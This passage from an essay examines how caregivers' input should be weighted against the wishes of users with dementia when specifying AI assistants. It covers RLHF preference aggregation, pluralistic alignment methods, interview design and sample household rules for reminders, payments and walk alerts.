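| Assumption about users who can't answer | Share of all users who want the alert off |
|---|---|
| Relatives are right | 61% |
| Relatives' figure is wrong by up to 20 points | 53% to 69% |
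| Nothing is known | 45% to 85% |

More than half of all users would want the alert off unless the relatives' figure was more than 27.5 points too high. The company may not know the size of the bias, but it can judge whether one that large is plausible.

### How training data sets the weights

A company that calculates an average has to decide how much each person's opinion counts, but chatbot developers can set this without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers raters choose, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

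Suppose a user asks the assistant whether to worry about a dizzy spell. It could answer directly or tell her to ask her family. Users supply 20 comparisons and prefer the direct answer 70% of the time. Caregivers supply 80 and prefer it 25% of the time. The pooled rate is

(20 × 70% + 80 × 25%) / 100 = 34%

The reward model therefore scores the direct answer lower, and training pushes the chatbot towards sending users to their families. Caregivers ended up counting four times as much as users without anyone deciding they should, probably because they were easier to recruit.

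Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the rate only to 47.5%, and the chatbot would still learn to refer people. It would learn to answer directly only if users had more than about 56% of the weight. If the goal is to estimate what users prefer, and the 45-point difference is the caregivers' bias, the weighting rule gives users' comparisons about 95% of the weight, which makes the estimate 68%.

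The reward model can't detect this problem from the pooled data. A rate of 34% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that two groups firmly disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the usual method responds to disagreement by moving the two answers' scores closer together, and keeps no separate record of the uncertainty.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell named this problem "hidden context" and analyzed it mathematically in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). The term covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most of the students rating it come from richer families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. The chatbot learns to mention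 the grant less, which helps most students slightly but could hurt poorer ones badly.

They proved that standard training on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats each of the others. This can produce odd results. Suppose caregivers make up 60% of raters and users 40%, and there are three possible answers:

- Caregivers prefer a referral to the family, then a direct answer, then a vague one.
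- Users prefer a direct answer, then a vague one, then a referral.

If raters see only the referral and the direct answer, the referral wins by 60% to 40%. Adding the vague answer, which nobody likes best, makes the direct answer win. The referral beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. The direct answer beats the referral 40% of the time and the vague answer every time, for an average of 70%. Raters who understood this could also lie about their second choice to help their first.

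The result depends on how developers collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that training follows the majority preference for each pair if only one rater judges each comparison. In that case, training would follow the caregivers' preferences here.

The instructions given to raters also affect whose views their ratings reflect. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries compared chatbot answers according to their own opinions and were told not to consider what others might value. That instruction makes sense when people are rating answers for themselves, but a caregiver who followed it while rating answers meant for someone with dementia would be giving their own view rather than that person's.

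Proxies' ratings can influence how chatbots they never saw are graded. For *CAREBench*, a test of child safety, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 risky requests, some from the point of view of a child and others from that of someone trying to harm one. No children took part; thirty parents and a clinical psychologist judged chatbots' answers. The researchers used those judgements to calibrate three AI models, which can grade any new chatbot automatically.

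For most of the requests, that seems right, since a child's opinion isn't needed to decide whether a chatbot should help an adult groom children. It is less clear when a lonely teenager has become attached to a chatbot, because a clumsy refusal might also do harm. The researchers deliberately left excessive refusals to other tests. They also describe the raters' task both as judging from the perspective of the people at risk and as judging "from the perspective of a parent", which may produce different answers. When a second parent rated the same answers, the two agreed 78% of the time, but that doesn't show whether a teenager would have agreed with either.

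### Keeping the groups apart

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the earliest well-known method for making the weights explicit. The method trains a model to predict how each individual rater would judge an online comment. The person running the system chooses a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system predicts how its members would vote. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied, and 14% of the decisions changed.

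In the dizziness example, a jury of nine users and three caregivers would favour the direct answer by about 59% to 41%. Jury learning forces the company to state and defend its ratio of users to caregivers, but it doesn't determine what that ratio should be. It also needs enough ratings from users to predict what they would say. If only two people with dementia rated anything, the nine user seats would mostly reflect those two people's views.

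Several newer methods learn a separate reward model for each group of raters. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, took people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, grouped them by preference, and found that a reward model for each group did better than a shared one. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested separate models with 60 simulated raters who liked short, detailed or technical answers. Separate models raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

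That second result calls for some caution because the raters were programs with tidy, artificial preferences, and the shared model was easy to beat, having done worse than chance. Grouping raters by taste also doesn't separate them by role. A caregiver who likes direct answers would be placed in the same group as most users, and the group's reward model would not show that the caregiver was speaking for someone else.

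Another approach changes how much each group counts. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reweights raters so that they match a representative panel of the public. This helps if the raters were unrepresentative, but it wouldn't help if they answered the wrong question. Matching caregivers to the population by age and income wouldn't turn their answers into those of the people they care for. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a model whose choices reflect each group's preferences in proportion to its size. The developer would still have to decide whether caregivers belong to the population.

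Most of these methods need some record of who rated what, and developers often don't have one. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), many open collections of preference data do not include raters' identities. Newer methods, such as the one in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), are designed to learn from anonymous ratings. It would be much cheaper for developers to record with each rating whether it came from a user or a proxy, and which question the proxy was answering. This doesn't require anyone's name, and the information is very hard to reconstruct later.

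### Should anyone average what people want?

Some researchers object to averaging people's preferences at all. Averaging ten imperfect readings of the same temperature makes sense because there is one true value to estimate. If seven users want the door alert off and three want it on, they want different things, and there is no true value of 0.3 to find. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even a method designed to respect diversity can fail if it ends by choosing a single answer for everyone. On this view, better weights only change which users don't get what they want.

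*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral, and that models should instead learn what each person wants. This is right for a setting that can differ between users, such as the door alert, as long as the assistant learns from the mother and not from a son who taps the buttons for her.

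But a company can't personalise everything. It has to choose what the assistant does before it knows anything about the user, and which features to build. If the company doesn't set weights for these decisions, whoever supplied the most data usually has the most influence over them.

The weighting rule supports asking the individual wherever possible. If the company wants to know what the mother thinks about her own alert, she is the whole group, so there is no sampling error. If her answer is also clear and steady, V_s is zero, and the formula gives her answer a weight of 1 and her son's a weight of 0.

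For a group, the company can use these calculations to decide whether to interview another user or another relative, whether a correction is likely to help, and whether an unknown bias could change the result, but not to choose the standard for judging proxies' answers. All the calculations here treat users' own answers as the truth, which suits questions about what users want better than questions of fact, such as how often they fall.

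It also can't settle how much the son's own interests should count. His wish for fewer interruptions at work is one of those interests, not a poor estimate of what his mother wants, so the company should weigh it separately.

The calculation also treats a small annoyance to many people as equivalent to a serious harm to a few if the averages match. A lock on outgoing calls might reassure most families but leave a woman with an abusive relative unable to phone for help. Estimating the average user's opinion precisely would not make that lock acceptable.

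## What should a specification process do with proxy input?

A company that has decided how much weight to give caregivers still has to question people, sort out their answers and write rules that its software can follow. So far it has asked only the son about his mother's assistant. Suppose it starts again and takes these steps:

1. Ask the user first, with whatever help she needs to answer.
2. Interview the proxy separately.
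3. Tell the proxy which question he is answering.
4. Label each statement with who made it and in what role.
5. Accept what the proxy has seen or heard, but mark his claims about her feelings as guesses.
6. Record his own needs as his.
7. Keep their disagreements on record instead of averaging them away.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence against a quicker one. But researchers and regulators already use most of the steps, and there is some evidence of what goes wrong without them.

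### Who speaks first, and who is in the room?

Whoever speaks first can set the agenda. Hsu, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Designing with Dynamics*, asked eight people with dementia and their family carers to imagine a robot that would help their relationship. Only the carers kept diaries beforehand, and the researchers took discussion topics from those diaries. One session opened with the times when a man called Sean "woke up with confusion", a topic taken from a diary he had never seen. The researchers later decided that they had favoured the carers' version of events and could have asked what usually happened in the morning.

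*Situated Participatory Design* (2023) used the opposite order in an assisted-living facility. Residents first designed a robot's behaviour. The researchers then spent about half an hour with each caregiver, asking whether the designs were reasonable and safe, who should adjust the robot for each resident, and how much oversight staff should have, so the caregivers were responding to the residents' ideas. A COVID-19 outbreak cut the caregiver interviews short, so the study is more useful as a model than as proof that the order works.

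Going first won't help the mother if she can't follow the task. In Hsu and colleagues' first workshop, participants had two minutes to invent a use for a robot in a situation, both chosen at random. The two people with dementia struggled, and their relatives took over. For the other six pairs, the researchers showed one robot and pictures based on each pair's own life, and the people with dementia said much more. But these pairs were different people and met the researchers online, so the simpler task may be only part of the reason.

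The clearest example of the case for separate interviews is Marian, who was 99. Her son suggested a robot that would look into her room at night. When the researchers asked what she thought, she said "No". After he explained how it would watch for signs of discomfort, she said it would help "a little". She may have changed her mind once she understood the idea, or she may have given way to her son. A private interview would at least have recorded her view before he began to persuade her.

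Dai and Moffatt also found that people with dementia often agreed with whatever their carers said. One wife told her husband, "You love the maps," and he replied, "Yes, I do." In this case it was true. The interviewer had watched him trace coastlines with his finger at a library group, and he later talked about maps at length without prompting.

But carers can also help people say things they couldn't say alone. When another man couldn't remember what he talked about with people he met, his wife told him to look at the table, where his paintings were, and he said, "Art?" He wouldn't have given that answer if she had been sent out of the room.

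The mother could therefore choose a helper to explain the questions without answering them, preferably someone who won't receive the alerts. If she wants her son there, he can join for the second half of the interview, and the interviewer should note when he came in. The company also needs her permission before it tells him what she said. Otherwise she may not mention anything that could hurt his feelings.

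### What he saw, what he guessed and what he needs

In *A Proxy-Stakeholder Approach to Requirements Engineering for Inclusive Navigation*, Wang, Madugalla and colleagues (2026) offer a three-stage framework for the son's interview. They interviewed 15 carers, support workers and health professionals who help people with cognitive impairments find their way around, and surveyed 80 others in similar roles. In the first stage, designers map everyone who supports the user and pick more than one kind of proxy. In the second, they ask proxies about concrete scenes, such as helping the user find a toilet in a busy shopping centre, and separate what proxies say on the user's behalf from their own views. In the third, they tag each statement with the kind of proxy who made it, then compare the groups instead of merging them.

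The tags need to be specific. Delgado and colleagues mention a project in which trained actors played patients, and "participant" would be a misleading label for an actor. A team should also write down why it used a proxy, so that others can judge whether it could have asked the user instead.

Wang and colleagues haven't tested whether their framework leads to better requirements. They encourage designers to use proxies to find features that users "wouldn't request but would benefit from", such as a tracking device for someone who hides a fear of getting lost. A carer may well notice such a fear. But a designer could justify almost any restriction this way, so designers should present such features to the user as suggestions.

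The researchers' own recommendations show why. They list features for users and carers separately. Live location monitoring is on the carers' list, which makes it clear whom it is for, along with ways for the user to refuse it or limit when it shares a location. However, proxies supplied both lists, and eight of the interviewees checked the results. The researchers accept that carers may not know what frustrates users or what they prefer.

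Drug regulation has a stricter version of the fifth step. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on measuring whether treatments help people, distinguishes patient-reported from observer-reported outcomes. Patients report how they feel, while observers, such as parents or carers, report what they have seen or heard. A daughter could report that her father winced three times when he stood up, but not that his pain was 7 out of 10.

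The agency treats proxy reports as a separate category. In a 2022 draft of the guidance, it defined a proxy report as one on the patient's experience "as if the individual were the patient", according to RAPS (2022), a society for people who work in medical regulation. That is close to the prediction question. In the draft, the agency advised researchers to measure behaviour instead when patients couldn't answer reliably, and RAPS says it still discourages proxy reports in the final version. The guidance isn't binding, and it concerns evidence about medical products, not what people want from a phone. It also leaves room for carers, because information collected by families counts as "patient experience data".

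*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* applied a similar filter to interviews about AI. The study drew conclusions about feelings and independence only from the 31 people with cognitive impairment who had spoken for themselves. When a caregiver described someone's inner state beyond what anyone could observe, it removed the statement or changed its status in the analysis. When caregivers' accounts conflicted with other people's, it kept the conflict and did not assume the caregivers were right.

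A simple test makes this filter easier to apply: could anyone else in the room have seen or heard it? "She pushed the phone away" passes, while "She hates the phone" doesn't. Here is how the company might sort what the son says about his mother's outings:

| What the son says | Label | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| "A neighbour had to walk her home in the spring." | Second-hand observation | Asks the neighbour what happened |
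| "She'd say it's her own business." | Prediction | Compares it with her answer |
| "She's frightened out there and won't admit it." | Guess about her feelings | Asks her, and doesn't base a setting on it |
| "Somebody ought to know if she's out after dark." | His view of what is good for her | Puts the idea to her |
| "I can't keep checking my phone at work." | His own need | Changes how his messages arrive |

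Discarding all of a caregiver's guesses could harm someone who can't speak. If a daughter says that a talking speaker frightens her father, she may be the only person who has noticed. The company should keep her guess, ask what she saw, and try a quieter voice to see whether he stops covering his ears. The FDA's stricter approach makes more sense later, when the company wants to show that the speaker has improved his life.

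Observations can mislead too, so the interviewer should ask how often she comes home safely as well as what went wrong. Alzheimer's Society's *Carers, Proxies and the Triangle of Care* gives similar advice to organisations that want feedback on dementia services. It treats what proxies have "heard and observed" as valuable, but advises great care with what they say about a person's experience or quality of life.

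### What if they still disagree?

Averaging two people's preferences can produce a design that neither wants. In Hsu and colleagues' study, a man with dementia wanted a robot that would prompt him and his wife to talk about their problems, but his wife wanted to "stay out of it and let the robot deal with him". A robot that drew her into half of their arguments would have suited neither of them.

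The company can handle a disagreement between the mother and son better if it knows what they disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, such as how steady she is, someone can check. If they disagree about what she wants, her answer settles it. He decides which jobs he is willing to do. She decides whether a risk is worth taking, as long as she can understand it, with help if she needs it.

Hsu and colleagues recommend letting conflicts come out, with a facilitator who makes sure both people can speak. Some designers would rather avoid the argument, especially if the mother and son have to live with it after the interviewer goes home. If the mother agrees to a joint meeting after the separate interviews, she and her son may find they disagree about less than they thought. If they don't, the company should keep a note of his objection beside the rule, so that whoever reviews it knows he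 never agreed.

### Writing a rule that she can live with

The man who needed a second person's face to move a reminder didn't mention any check of whether he could do it alone. A better rule restricts a single decision, and only after the person has had trouble making it even with help. A diagnosis is not enough to justify a restriction, because someone who can't manage a bank transfer may still be able to buy milk.

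It would also be demeaning to make adults pass a test before they could buy milk. The mother should be free to decide unless whoever wants a restriction can show why she needs it. One bad morning isn't enough evidence, because people with dementia can have good and bad days, and the screen itself may be confusing.

"Dignity of risk" is the claim that people are owed the chance to take reasonable risks. Robert Perske made the phrase well known in a 1972 article about people with intellectual disabilities, arguing that too much protection can take away their dignity. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* cites Tanis and Lewis, who make the same argument for people with cognitive disabilities. People learn from small failures, and a life without risk lacks much of what makes life worth living.

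But the phrase doesn't tell a designer which risks are reasonable, and a company could use it to excuse neglect. A designer can ask how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and what she would lose by avoiding the risk. Buying too much milk wastes a little money, whereas sending her savings to a fraudster could change the rest of her life.

She also needs to see the rule and be able to object to it. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, asked 825 US adults, with an average age of 64, about technology that a relative or other supporter might use in their care. These are the shares who rated each form of control very or extremely important:

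- Pausing the technology when they wanted privacy: 94%
- Controlling when a video-calling robot was on: 88%
- Trying a technology before deciding to keep it: 84%
- Getting an occasional reminder of what information it collects: 76%
- Having their supporter check whether they had changed their mind: 67%

Most people were not against monitoring. For example, 71% were at least somewhat comfortable with their main supporter tracking their location while they drove. Berridge and colleagues conclude that this comfort depends on having control, but they asked about comfort before they mentioned the controls, and didn't compare comfort with and without them. The survey shows that people want these controls, but it didn't measure how many would refuse a device without them.

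It is also easy to call something important when doing so requires no trade-off. The respondents were 96% white, about three-quarters had a degree, and nearly all used a computer every day. About a quarter reported memory problems, and the researchers found no clear sign that this group cared less about control. People who had a parent with dementia were less likely to be among those who rated the controls most highly. Perhaps caring for a parent makes safety seem more important. If so, a company that recruits caregivers to choose its controls may end up offering too few controls.

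Because of her dementia, she might forget that she has pressed the pause button. The pause could end by itself the next morning, and the assistant could tell her when it starts again. Pausing shouldn't send her son a message, or she wouldn't get much privacy from it.

Finally, each restriction needs a review date. Without one, a setting a son chose for his mother after a bad week could still be in place five years later. For someone with mild dementia, the restriction should end on that date unless someone gives a new reason to keep it. If lifting it could put a person in serious danger, it can stay until the review, but the company should make sure the review isn't put off indefinitely.

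### Can a company afford all this?

Interviews cost money, but perhaps less than a company expects. Interviews in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* lasted 35 to 55 minutes. If a company spent 45 minutes with each of 20 users and 30 minutes with each of their caregivers, it would need

20 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.5 = 25 hours

of interviewing. Recruiting people and analysing what they say would take much longer, but the company only has to do this once for each version of a product. It can't interview every customer at such length, but the assistant could ask the mother three short questions through her kitchen speaker and send the son's questions to his phone. A small company that can't afford separate interviews could still label who said what, which costs almost nothing.

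A company's lawyers may worry more about liability for a fall than about interview costs. If the mother gets hurt after the company lets her turn off an alert, her family might sue. The son's approval may not protect the company much if he has no legal authority over her decisions, and a company that promises to watch her could also face a claim when an alert fails. A record of what the company told her and what she chose is probably more useful than a box her son ticked, though the law differs between countries and the company would need legal advice. If its lawyers still insist on a restriction, the company should tell her that the restriction is there to protect the company.

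If a user with severe impairment is walking into traffic, staff or relatives should stop her without waiting for the company to interview her. Dignity of risk doesn't require them to let her continue, because someone who no longer understands what a car can do isn't choosing to take a risk. She may still be able to choose between a walk with a companion and an hour in a garden. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* concluded that protective restrictions gave people with severe impairment necessary safeguards but could take independence away from people with mild impairment, so a rule written for the first group shouldn't become everyone's default.

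For people who can't answer, the company will have to depend more on caregivers' observations. It should include someone other than the main caregiver in the review, and treat repeated resistance as a reason to reconsider the rule.

Caregivers also have a fair complaint, because they often have to run these systems. The son charges his mother's phone, fills her pill box and answers the assistant's messages. If he gives up, much of the system stops working. He is entitled to refuse any of these jobs. If he won't take calls at night, the company has to find someone else to take them or tell his mother that nobody will answer.

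That doesn't entitle him to decide what she may do. "I'll take the calls if you carry your phone" can be a reasonable bargain, though it puts pressure on someone who depends on him. The company can reduce the pressure by letting her name other contacts. She can also use her private interview to say if she is afraid of him.

### Three rules for one household

Suppose the company now interviews the mother and the son. She wants to move her own reminders because her hairdresser keeps changing the day. The interviewer asks her to move one, and she does it and repeats the new time correctly. Her son wants to lock them all, because he found two full compartments in her pill box last month. Her pharmacist says that only one of her medicines has to be taken at particular hours. The company writes:

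> She can change any reminder herself. If she moves the one for her timed medicine outside the hours the pharmacist set, the assistant explains why the time matters and asks her to confirm. It does not contact her son. These rules are due for review in six months.

The full compartments show that she missed some pills, but not that moving a reminder was the cause. If she keeps missing the timed medicine after moving its reminder, the company could lock the time of that reminder and leave the others as they are. If she has no trouble for six months, the company can drop the extra question.

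On payments, she wants to buy groceries and presents without asking anyone, but would like some protection from strangers because she once paid for a repair she didn't need. Her son wants to approve every payment. He has seen a bank statement showing that she paid the window cleaner twice in March. In a trial with sample bills, she buys groceries easily, but on two different days she doesn't notice that she has already paid a bill.

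> Payments to shops and people she has paid before go through at once, up to a weekly limit that she chooses. If a payment looks like a repeat, the assistant shows her the earlier one and asks whether she wants to pay again. A first payment to anyone new waits until the next day, and she can cancel it or ask someone she has chosen for advice. These rules are due for review in three months.

This deals with the double payment without giving the son control of her shopping. Someone else could advise her instead of him. If she still pays bills twice after seeing the earlier payment, she could agree to have someone check her bills, but not her groceries. A serious fraud attempt might justify a longer wait for new payees. If nothing goes wrong in three months, small first payments can go through immediately.

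The mother doesn't want anyone to get a message about her daytime walks, and she gives the same answer a few days later when the interviewer asks the question the other way round. But she would like someone to notice if she didn't come home at night. Her son had predicted the first answer but not the second, which is close to what he wanted himself. The neighbour says she walked the mother home in the spring because the pavement was icy, not because the mother was lost. A physiotherapist finds the mother steady on level ground and less steady on steps.

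> The assistant sends no message when she goes out. If she is still out an hour after dark, it rings her phone. If she doesn't answer within 15 minutes, it tells her neighbour, and then her son, that she isn't home yet. It doesn't send her location. She can turn this off for an evening or for good. This arrangement is due for review in three months.

The neighbour has agreed to be the first contact, so the son will get fewer calls at work on winter afternoons. He also wanted a daily message saying that his mother was home. She refused because he would then know every time she had been out. The company has recorded that he still disagrees.

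If she got lost, the company would ask her again, perhaps suggesting that the assistant share her location only when she was late and didn't answer her phone. A daytime fall wouldn't justify bringing back the original alert, since telling her son that she has left the house can't stop her from falling. A button that calls for help might be more useful. If she could no longer explain what the messages were for, even with help, the company would have to rely more on what her son and neighbour saw, and review the rule more often.
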